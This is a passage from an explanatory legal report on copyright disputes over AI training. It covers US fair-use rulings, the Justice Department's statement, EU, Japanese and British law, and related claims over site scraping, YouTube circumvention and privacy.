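The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has partly resolved this circularity by limiting which lost licence fees count. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which concerned company scientists photocopying journal articles, it counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licences, so Texaco lost. In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let its clients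 search them and watch clips. It found the service somewhat transformative but not fair use, partly because TVEyes had deprived Fox News of licensing revenue.

Those precedents matter now because the largest AI copyright case is in New York. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, cites *Texaco* in its brief there and argues that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Sag (2026) answers in an amicus brief that owners cannot control the market for transformative uses of their work. He adds that licences bought for access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not prove that a broader market exists, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible.

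Sag's point about access and lawsuits fits the news agreements and the record labels' deals with Suno and Udio. HarperCollins's offer to its authors is harder for him to explain, because it was for training and didn't settle a lawsuit. A court that follows *Texaco* could reasonably find that a market for training licenses exists for books from large publishers but not for blog posts, and fair use doesn't require the same answer for both.

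### Judging the training or judging the product

The California judges and the Third Circuit seem to disagree about the purpose of the copying, largely because they compared different things. Alsup and Chhabria compared the purpose of a book, which is to be read, with the purpose of training, which is to make a model that can write. The Third Circuit compared the purpose of a headnote with the purpose of the finished search engine. The comparison was also easy in Ross's case because its product did one job, which Westlaw already did. Claude and Llama, by contrast, draft emails, translate, write code and answer questions, and few people use them instead of reading a particular novel.

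If other courts adopt the Third Circuit's approach, the kind of work a model was trained on may matter more than the training itself. A chatbot that tells a user what happened in Congress yesterday serves a purpose close to a newspaper's, and a model trained on textbooks that explains photosynthesis serves a purpose close to a textbook's. A novelist would find it harder to argue that a general chatbot serves the purpose of her novel, unless people are using it to generate novels. The *New York Times* therefore has more to gain from *Ross* than most of the authors who are suing alongside it.

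AI firms have a serious counterargument that a model passing on only facts gives readers what the law leaves free, because nobody owns facts. Ross could make much the same argument, because it showed its users only public court opinions. It lost because it had copied protected text to build its product when it did not need to.

The evidence also differed. Thomson Reuters could point to law firms that had dropped Westlaw for Ross. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not complained of infringing output, and those in *Kadrey* had almost no proof of lost sales. Neither California judge has yet decided a case brought by a novelist with sales figures from before and after large numbers of AI imitations appeared.

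### Does it matter where the copies came from?

Alsup and Chhabria treated piracy differently, although Anthropic and Meta had both used pirate libraries. Alsup considered acquiring and keeping pirated books a separate use, which later training on some of them could not excuse. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose. Piracy could still have counted against Meta if it had shown bad faith or helped sustain the pirate sites, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that the sites benefited.

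The judges disagree partly because the facts differed. Alsup emphasized that Anthropic planned to keep everything permanently, even what it never used for training. Still, under Alsup's approach a firm that pirates a book owes damages even if its training is lawful, while under Chhabria's it may owe nothing.

Ross did not use pirate sites, but its people were not candid with Westlaw. According to Brinsa, a footnote in the opinion describes how Ross tried to gain access with a law-firm investor's login after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo lawyer, and another used a student account. The court said that good faith, to the extent it still matters in fair use, weighed against Ross.

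Where OpenAI got its training material is at issue in the New York case. The Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag treats acquiring pirated copies as a question of market harm and rejects the idea that it is a separate use. On that approach, the natural measure of the harm is the price of one copy. Authors would much prefer Alsup's approach, which treats the piracy as a separate infringement and so opens the way to statutory damages.

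### The Justice Department takes a side

On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement of interest in the New York litigation. The government may file one in any lawsuit without being a party or asking permission, and the judge is free to ignore it. The *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) urges the court to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text violates copyright law.

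They distinguish between collecting works, training the model and answering users, and they argue only about training. During training, they say, OpenAI copies text to learn statistical patterns such as vocabulary and syntax, and does not reproduce an author's expression for anyone to read. Drawing on both California rulings, they call this use "spectacularly" transformative because articles are meant to inform or entertain readers, while the copies are used to build a model.

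Sag, who has made similar arguments since 2009, agrees with most of this but thinks the Department separates training from output too neatly. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories that closely reproduce J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He says it would be artificial to claim that we can learn nothing from those stories about the copying that produced the model. He would analyse training and output separately but have judges consider a firm's conduct over output when they assess its training. He does not think this helps the *New York Times* much, because in his view getting a model to repeat an article under abnormal conditions does not show that its training was unfair.

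The Department's lawyers confine their argument to training and acknowledge that each stage may raise its own copyright questions. Judge Stein could therefore accept their whole argument and still hold OpenAI liable for how it obtained the books, much as Alsup did with Anthropic.

The lawyers also argue that AI matters to intelligence work and weapons systems, so a rule that hampers American developers helps foreign rivals that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. They say that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and that the fees would mostly subsidise old media companies, which own the largest archives. They take no position on whether licensing everything would be feasible.

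The competition argument, like Carrier and Slater's, is much weaker if the fee is a share of revenue. The Department also says that language models help writers with few resources, who could, for example, generate a picture for an article that might otherwise need a photographer or a licence. The writer benefits, but the photographer loses the job, which is what critics of the AI firms are complaining about. The example is therefore a poor reason to think that nobody is harmed.

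Sag says it would be surprising if a court cited the national interest as its reason for reading the fair use statute one way or the other, but not if the point had some unstated influence. Ross brought the Department's statement to the Third Circuit's attention, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross later that month. The Department's argument is about language models that generate text, so Thomson Reuters could easily distinguish Ross's case. The Department also objects to market dilution as a theory of harm.

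### *In re OpenAI*

The New York litigation, *In re OpenAI*, combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. Judge Sidney Stein has overseen the combined cases since April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. On 6 November he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

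The outsiders include more than creators and technology firms, and some formally support neither side. The screenwriters' and actors' unions, the record industry, the newspaper trade groups and the economist Joseph Stiglitz back the plaintiffs. The technology lobby and the image generator Midjourney back OpenAI and Microsoft, as do the American Library Association and Authors Alliance. Several prominent law professors, including Sag, formally support neither party, nor does the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh, say in their brief that they advocate no outcome, but they argue that training licences are workable, which helps the plaintiffs.

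OpenAI quoted 20 of its supporters' briefs, including the US government's, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for statutory damages at the ordinary minimum of $750 each, the total would be $8.1 billion, about a quarter of OpenAI's reported costs for 2025.

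The written arguments on summary judgment are complete, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), published in late November. Judge Stein still has to schedule a hearing, and will then decide the case on agreed facts. He has to follow the Second Circuit, so he is bound by *Texaco*, *TVEyes* and its 2015 ruling that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable, but not by *Bartz*, *Kadrey* or *Ross*. The Copyright Alliance says that the Google case is different, and that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* has undermined the fair use rulings OpenAI relies on.

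In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court considered Andy Warhol's silkscreen of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph. Warhol's foundation had licensed the silkscreen to a magazine, and the photographer also earned money by licensing her work to magazines. The court held that the purposes were too similar for the new style to matter. Rightsholders read this as a warning against calling any new technology transformative. The Justice Department cites the decision's requirement to examine each specific use of a work, and infers that training must be judged separately from output.

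### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The case closest to a ruling may be the one in California in which the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic over the lyrics of 499 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee in March 2026 to hold that Anthropic infringed the lyrics both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output, and that neither was fair use. Unlike *Bartz*, the case includes a complaint about output.

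Anthropic filed its own request in April, arguing that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, are responsible for any lyrics the model outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). It also pointed out that the lyrics were only a small part of a vast body of copyrighted material. In August the publishers used that point against Anthropic, arguing that a firm with no particular need for their songs has no excuse for copying them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

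That exchange exposes a difficulty for every AI firm. If a firm argues that no single work matters much to its model, the harm to any one owner looks small, but the firm then has a harder time explaining why it had to take that owner's work. The Third Circuit's line about ease and necessity, which came six weeks later, supports the publishers, although it does not bind a court in California. Anthropic's best reply is that a model needs an enormous amount of text, and that the same objection would apply to every work in the collection until there was nothing left to train on. Ross could not have made this argument, because it had a free substitute. Whether AI firms have a substitute depends on how good a model they could build from old books, licensed archives and text that nobody owns.

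Judge Lee's comments have given both sides reason for concern. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, she seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use and said that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

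Publishers have also accused Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs. A federal judge dismissed those claims on 4 November but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissal did not settle whether training on the 499 songs was fair use.

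## Can firms avoid copyright by choosing where and through whom they train?

The American fair use rulings cover only copying done in the United States. Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs what people do on its own territory. If a developer trains a model outside Europe, the local rules apply to the training even if the developer later releases the model in Europe, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). Two developers who train identical models on the same novel, one in Virginia and one in Munich, could therefore be in different legal positions.

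A developer could train wherever copyright law is most permissive. It could also leave part of the copying to others, such as a research group with an exemption that companies lack.

### The rules in the EU, Japan and the UK

The EU has no general fair use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining unless the owner has opted out. Both require lawful access to the work.

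Lawmakers agreed on this text before anyone was selling chatbots, and lawyers have argued since about whether mining includes training a model that writes. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, thought the exceptions could cover some of the copying behind generative AI but certainly not every stage. Szpunar (2026), who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a view friendlier to the firms. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, of 3 November 2026, he told the judges that Article 4 generally permits training. In his view the exception also passes the "three-step test", an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria applied a similar test of market harm and thought AI firms were most exposed on that point.

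The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule, and its conclusion comes with conditions. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a developer may not collect material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. Meta's and Anthropic's pirate downloads would have broken the first condition.

A developer must also respect opt-outs, which have to be machine-readable for online material. Szpunar accepts as valid both robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers may collect from a website, and Google's setting for refusing AI training. He thinks a sentence in a site's terms of service might also be valid if current crawlers can reliably understand it. On that reasoning, an opt-out that no crawler could read in 2021 may be valid in 2026 because crawlers have improved.

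The opt-out gives creators limited protection because whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file. A photographer whose pictures appear on an agency's site or a fan's blog cannot change that site's file. Bots also ignore opt-outs, and Cooper and colleagues report that those fetching pages to answer a user's question on the spot increasingly do so.

Japan gives developers far more room. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. It covers companies, contains no opt-out and does not require lawful access. The exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In its 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The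 agency also thought the exception does not cover training a model to reproduce the expression in particular works, because people will enjoy the result.

British law is much stricter. Since 2014 it has allowed copying for computer analysis only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain needs a licence. The government's preferred change was a general exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) reports that of more than 11,500 responses to the government's consultation, only 3 percent supported that plan and 88 percent wanted licences in every case. These figures fall short of the "something like a public mandate" that Kochetkov sees in them, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and those whose living is at stake are the most likely to do so. Still, ministers had trouble ignoring the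 responses. Parliament required them to report on the question by 18 March 2026, and in that report the government said it no longer had a preferred option, so the 2014 rule stayed in place.

A company that wanted legal certainty would therefore train in Japan and avoid Britain. *Getty Images v. Stability AI* was the first test of whether avoiding Britain works.

### *Getty*: training outside the country

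Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. There was evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's pictures, but not that it had done so in Britain. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* records that Getty accepted this by the time of the trial and dropped its claim over training. Getty also dropped its claim over the generator's output, and its claim to database rights ended along with those two.

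Getty was left with the rule against secondary infringement, which makes it unlawful to import or deal in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. The typical case is a crate of pirated records. Getty argued that a model can be an infringing copy without containing any pictures, as long as making its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done the work in Britain.

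On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloadable model can qualify. She rejected the rest of the argument because Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and so was not a copy of them. Getty won only a small trade mark point, because early versions of the generator put something like its watermark on a few pictures.

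If Getty's reading were right, the place of training would hardly matter to a firm with British customers, because it would be unlawful to import any model trained abroad in a way that British law forbids. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. According to Tobitt (2025), she said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge also had the court's order state that she had not ruled on the training claim. So no British court has yet decided whether training a commercial model in Britain infringes copyright, although the statute strongly suggests that it does.

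The case also shows how much secrecy helps a developer. Only the developer knows for certain where its servers were, and a copyright owner who cannot prove that any of the copying took place in Britain has no British claim over the training.

### *GEMA*: copies inside the model

On 11 November 2025, a week after the *Getty* ruling, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion on whether a model held copies. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

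The court inferred from this that the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models contained the lyrics, and held that memorising a work in this way counts as reproduction. It found a second infringement when the chatbot printed the lyrics, and held OpenAI responsible for that, not the users who had typed the requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that Germany's version of Article 4 did not help OpenAI, because the exception allows copies made to analyse works and the court did not think that keeping the lyrics in the model was analysis.

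The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, IRIS Merlin (2026) reports. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how much revenue the copying brought in. It appealed in early December 2025 to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case could then go to the EU's Court of Justice.

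The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested because the evidence differed. Getty had not shown that Stable Diffusion stored any of its pictures, while GEMA could get the model in its case to output lyrics. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* concludes that a developer could in principle infringe in Britain by supplying a model, if an owner proved that the model stored copies. GEMA's evidence might therefore have done much better in London than Getty's.

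### *Like Company*: answers written from live pages

Szpunar's opinion comes from *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian websites funded by advertising. It complained that Google had trained its Gemini models on the sites' articles, and that the Gemini chatbot retold them to users. A Budapest court referred four questions to the EU court in April 2025, and the judges heard the case in March 2026.

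Chatbots like Gemini often search the web and write answers from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes a publisher's only example. In July 2023 the publisher's site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. When someone asked Gemini for a summary, it added a 25-metre pool and worried critics, neither of which appeared in the article.

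Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he gave his view on training only for completeness. He wanted the court to concentrate on the chatbot's answers, which fall under a separate EU right that protects press publishers when online services use their articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks an answer can infringe this right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test.

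A firm can train a model once, in any country, but retrieval happens every time a European asks a question. Szpunar thinks the press publishers' right can cover that retrieval without breaching territoriality. On that view, a developer that moved its training to Tokyo would still have to deal with European publishers whenever its chatbot read their websites for a European customer.

### One model in London and Munich

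Suppose a company copies millions of web pages onto servers in Virginia and trains a chatbot there. The pages include a Munich songwriter's lyrics and a London photographer's pictures. The company then sells subscriptions in both cities. The table gives the legal position as of early December 2026.

| What the company does | Can a London court reach it? | Can a Munich court reach it? |
|---|---|---|
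| Copies the works and trains in Virginia | No | No |
| Supplies the model for download, or puts it on a local server | Only if the model holds copies (*Getty*, on appeal) | Yes, if the model holds copies (*GEMA*, on appeal) |
| Shows a local customer the songwriter's lyrics | Probably, but Getty dropped its claim over output | Yes (*GEMA*, on appeal) |
| Rewrites a local newspaper's article from its website | Probably, if it copies the wording | Yes, on Szpunar's test, if it copies the wording |
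| Sells a new song in the songwriter's style | No, because style is free | No, because style is free |

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by choosing where to store its model. The Munich order forbids OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, as Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* notes, so a company could keep its model in Virginia and let Germans use it over the internet. It would also be hard to argue that such a model had been imported into Britain. Developers that let people download their models, as Stability did, are more exposed than those that sell access to a chatbot.

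The remaining issue is the chatbot's answers, which the company can filter. If the filter stops the chatbot from printing lyrics, the songwriter has no infringing output to sue over and loses most of her evidence that the model contains her work, since GEMA proved its case with the chatbot's own answers. With a foreign server and a good filter, the company could serve both cities and leave their courts little to rule on.

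The songwriter and the photographer could still sue in the United States, where the copying happened. Fair use would decide the case, and even if they won, they might recover little. A foreign owner may sue without registering her work, but she cannot claim statutory damages unless she registered in time. Few songwriters in Munich register their lyrics with the US Copyright Office, so she would probably have to prove what the copying cost her.

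A European court could change this by deciding that its own copyright law applies to models offered in its market, even if they were trained elsewhere. To decide whether a country's law covers an online act, European judges often ask whether the service targets people there. According to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, Szpunar once suggested that even this might not be necessary. He did so in a case about a television broadcast reaching viewers, which is closer to a chatbot's answer than to training. At the *Like Company* hearing, he asked Google where training takes place and which law applies to it, according to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. His opinion also discusses this issue, but among the questions he considers hypothetical, so the judges can decide the case without ruling on it.

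### A nonprofit in the middle

LAION, a German nonprofit, published a list of links and captions for almost six billion images on the web. Stability trained Stable Diffusion on images from parts of the list. LAION built the list with software that downloaded each image and checked that the caption matched. One image was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued LAION in Hamburg. The image was on the website of an agency whose terms forbade automated collection.

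In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under Germany's version of Article 3, the research exception. The court held that the exception applied even though companies also trained on the list, because LAION had published it free of charge for researchers too. It also suggested, without deciding, that an opt-out written in ordinary language could be valid. The Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025, but held that the agency's opt-out terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, so Article 4 protected LAION as well. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) lists the case as still on appeal in February 2026.

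The research exemption does not pass to the company, although critics call this arrangement data laundering. LAION's list contains links, not pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to download the images again, and each download needs its own legal justification. In the EU that is Article 4, which lets rightsholders opt out, and in the United States it is fair use. A nonprofit that handed over the pictures themselves would also face legal trouble, because the EU exceptions allow it to make copies for mining but not to distribute them to the public.

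Companies still gain when a nonprofit builds the dataset, because the nonprofit bears the cost of finding and sorting billions of images and, under Article 3, may include works whose owners have opted out. Cooper and colleagues note that fewer than one in a thousand entries on LAION's list came with any licence information, so a careful company would have to go back to every website to see what the owner wanted. A company may even help to pay for the nonprofit's work. The directive denies the research exemption only if a company has decisive influence over the research body and gets preferential access to the results. Publishing the dataset to everyone avoids this exclusion, because nobody gets it first.

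This openness also helps creators. Kneschke could sue because he could find his picture on the list, whereas an artist who suspects that a company has scraped her work for a private dataset usually has no way to check. Simply banning companies from using research datasets might push them to collect everything themselves, in secret.

### Following the law of the place

AI firms can fairly say that they are only obeying the law of the country they work in, as everyone does. Nobody accuses a publisher of evasion for printing a novel in a country where its copyright has expired. If every country applied its copyright law to copying done abroad, developers everywhere would have to follow the strictest law in the world, and people in Japan would in effect live under British copyright rules. Regulatory arbitrage also implies that a firm chose its location to escape a rule, which an American company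 has not done if it trains in Virginia because its engineers and data centres are there.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under the copyright directive. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to providers that did all their training outside the EU. According to MLex, the aim is to stop developers who train elsewhere and ignore opt-outs from gaining an advantage over those who train in Europe and honour them.

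Whether the EU can do this is disputed. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines the conflict with territoriality, and Quintais told MLex that the recital brings more confusion than clarity. Cooper and colleagues call the EU's claims to apply its copyright rules abroad legally doubtful. The EU may refuse to admit a car that fails its crash tests, wherever it was built, but respecting opt-outs is a rule about how a model is made, and nobody can detect a breach by inspecting the finished model. The rule resembles a ban on importing goods made with forced labour, which governments do enact but struggle to enforce. A recital also cannot create an obligation that the articles of a law do not contain, so much depends on how judges read the word "policy" in Article 53.

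Supporters of the opt-out think it is a reasonable condition for access to European customers. Biga (2026) prefers it to compulsory licences in *The Battle for Data*, a brief that Meta paid for. He wants a standard format so that developers know which opt-outs count. He admits that no rule can maximise the benefits to both AI firms and copyright owners. He also says copyright still protects owners when a model's output copies their work. That is true, but it protects the songwriter in Munich only when the chatbot repeats her lyrics.

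A common standard for opting out of training may be close. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared robots.txt signal against training, though it will not cover live retrieval. Firms that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to follow robots.txt and to ensure that opting out doesn't make a site harder to find in search engines. Without that second promise, a newspaper might have to choose between letting firms train on its articles and disappearing from Google.

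An opt-out lets a copyright owner refuse the use of her work for training, but it does not require anyone to pay her. She also cannot enforce the AI Act herself. The European Commission does that, and it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer in Virginia ignored the songwriter's opt-out, she would have to persuade the Commission to act. She could not sue in Munich over the training, because none of the copying took place in Germany.

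## Which obligations besides copyright do AI firms avoid?

A songwriter in Munich may have no copyright claim over training in Virginia, but a developer can still break other laws when it gathers text and music. Many websites have terms of use, and some have technical locks. Privacy law protects people mentioned in a text, whoever owns the copyright. Newer laws require developers to describe their training data, and performers have rights over their voices.

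Some critics therefore argue more broadly that AI firms undercut publishers, studios and human creators by avoiding a range of duties that those competitors have to meet. This is true of a given duty only if the competitors do have to meet it and avoiding it saves AI firms significant money.

### Site terms and robots.txt

The discussion site Reddit sells AI firms access to its users' posts. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for taking posts without such a deal. Reddit's user agreement forbids commercial scraping, and its robots.txt file disallowed bots. National Law Review's *Beyond Copyright* summarises Reddit's allegations that Anthropic refused an agreement, got around limits on how often one address can request data, and made more than 100,000 unauthorised requests, which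 took up Reddit's server capacity.

Reddit sued for breach of contract, interference with its servers and three other wrongs under state law, but not for copyright infringement. Its users own the copyright in their posts, as Masnick and Dark Helmet (2026) point out in *dmca 1201*, a collection of Techdirt articles, when discussing a related lawsuit. Suing for breach of contract also has a tactical advantage, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

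Anthropic argued that federal copyright law overrides ("pre-empts") Reddit's state claims because they protect essentially the same rights. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and returned the case to state court. She found that each claim had an "extra element" beyond copying, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) cautions that the order decided only where to hear the case, and that its statements about Anthropic's conduct rest on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic argued pre-emption again before a San Francisco judge in August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

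A publisher that complains only of unpaid use has a weaker case. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles. According to Sookman (2025), Judge Stein dismissed that claim as pre-empted in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025. Reddit, by contrast, had tied its enrichment claim to how Anthropic accessed its site.

Ziff Davis also argued that OpenAI had broken a technical lock by ignoring robots.txt. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which people can ignore. Ziff Davis then alleged that OpenAI had reconfigured its bot to ignore the file after employees found that obeying it hindered their work. Stein rejected that claim too, because robots.txt has no effect unless the bot's maker chooses to obey it. Under Advocate General Szpunar's reading of EU law, the same file is a valid opt-out that a developer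 must respect.

If Reddit proves its allegations, Anthropic broke a rule and will have to pay afterwards. Ignoring robots.txt in the United States comes closer to breaking no rule, at least under the law on technical locks. Google's $60 million deal is good evidence that skipping the licence saves money, but that sum is less than one percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, and it includes live access to new posts. If Reddit wins, the money will go to Reddit, not to the people who wrote the posts.

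### The lock on YouTube

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it unlawful to get around an "access control", a lock that stops people from reaching a work without authority. It does not ban getting around a "copy control", which lets people see or hear a work but stops them from copying it, though it does ban supplying tools for getting around one. A good deal of money now depends on whether YouTube uses an access control or a copy control.

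YouTube hides the address of each video's underlying file with a "rolling cipher", a code that changes periodically. Record companies suing Suno, the AI song generator, asked how it had obtained its training data. In May 2025 Suno answered that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with the free tools YT-DL and YT-DLP. The companies then asked to add a claim for bypassing the cipher.

Suno replied that anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free, so the cipher can only be a copy control. Saylor (2026) allowed the new claim on 18 August in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*. He compared YouTube to encrypted DVDs, which courts have long treated as locked even though anyone with a licensed player can watch them. He wrote that, by Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with every disc.

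He left the main question open because nobody had yet shown him how the tools work. If the tools reach the file using a key that YouTube issues, Suno may not have circumvented anything. In the case against Udio, Hellerstein (2026) reached much the same position in April in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, and noted that a related case was pending before the Second Circuit.

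Judges have also let video creators pursue claims over YouTube scraping against both the video generator Runway and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* and *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. But in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's lock-breaking suit against SerpApi, a firm that scrapes Google's search results, though Masnick reports that Google may file again.

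Human creators are under the same rule, so AI firms are not escaping a duty that their competitors bear. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) describes a ruling that let a YouTuber sue over clips ripped from his videos for reaction videos. The difference is scale, since a song generator needs a vast catalogue while a reaction video needs only a few clips.

Suno may owe large damages if it broke the law against circumventing access controls. The statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. A firm that ripped a million recordings would owe between $200 million and $2.5 billion, and the lower sum is close to two-thirds of Suno's annualised revenue. Some courts have held that fair use does not excuse breaking an access control, so the claim could succeed even if the training was lawful. How much Suno saved is unknown because the price of the licence it later took from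 Warner is secret.

### The Canadian publishers' suit

Canadian news publishers have combined these claims in one lawsuit. On 6 October 2026, Postmedia, Torstar, *The Globe and Mail* and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in Ontario (Karadeglija, 2026, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*). They accuse it of infringing copyright, breaching their websites' terms of service and getting around technical protections. They also say that Anthropic still copies their pages when users ask Claude questions. They have not yet proved these claims in court, and Anthropic did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

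Some of these claims may do better than their American equivalents. The US rule on pre-emption, which Anthropic is using against Reddit, does not apply in Ontario. The lock-breaking claim depends on what the locks were. In an earlier Canadian suit against OpenAI, publishers listed paywalls, subscriptions and copyright disclaimers as safeguards, according to JD Supra's *Canadian News Outlets Seek What Could Amount to Billions From OpenAI*. A paywall blocks readers who haven't paid, but a disclaimer generally states a restriction without blocking access. Sookman thinks Canadian judges could well look to the American rulings, because the two countries' statutes on technical protection are similar.

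### Personal data in scraped text

Scraped web pages often contain people's names and details of their illnesses, arrests and family quarrels. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes this information to have a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to the person.

After investigating ChatGPT for more than a year, Italy's privacy regulator found that OpenAI had trained the chatbot on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had not told people enough about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million (about $15.6 million at the time) and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

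On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Italian data protection authority's entire order against OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one EU country answers mostly to that country's regulator for its cross-border activity. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024, nine months before the Italian authority's decision. The court held that the Italian authority should have handed the file to Ireland, even though the alleged breaches came before the recognition.

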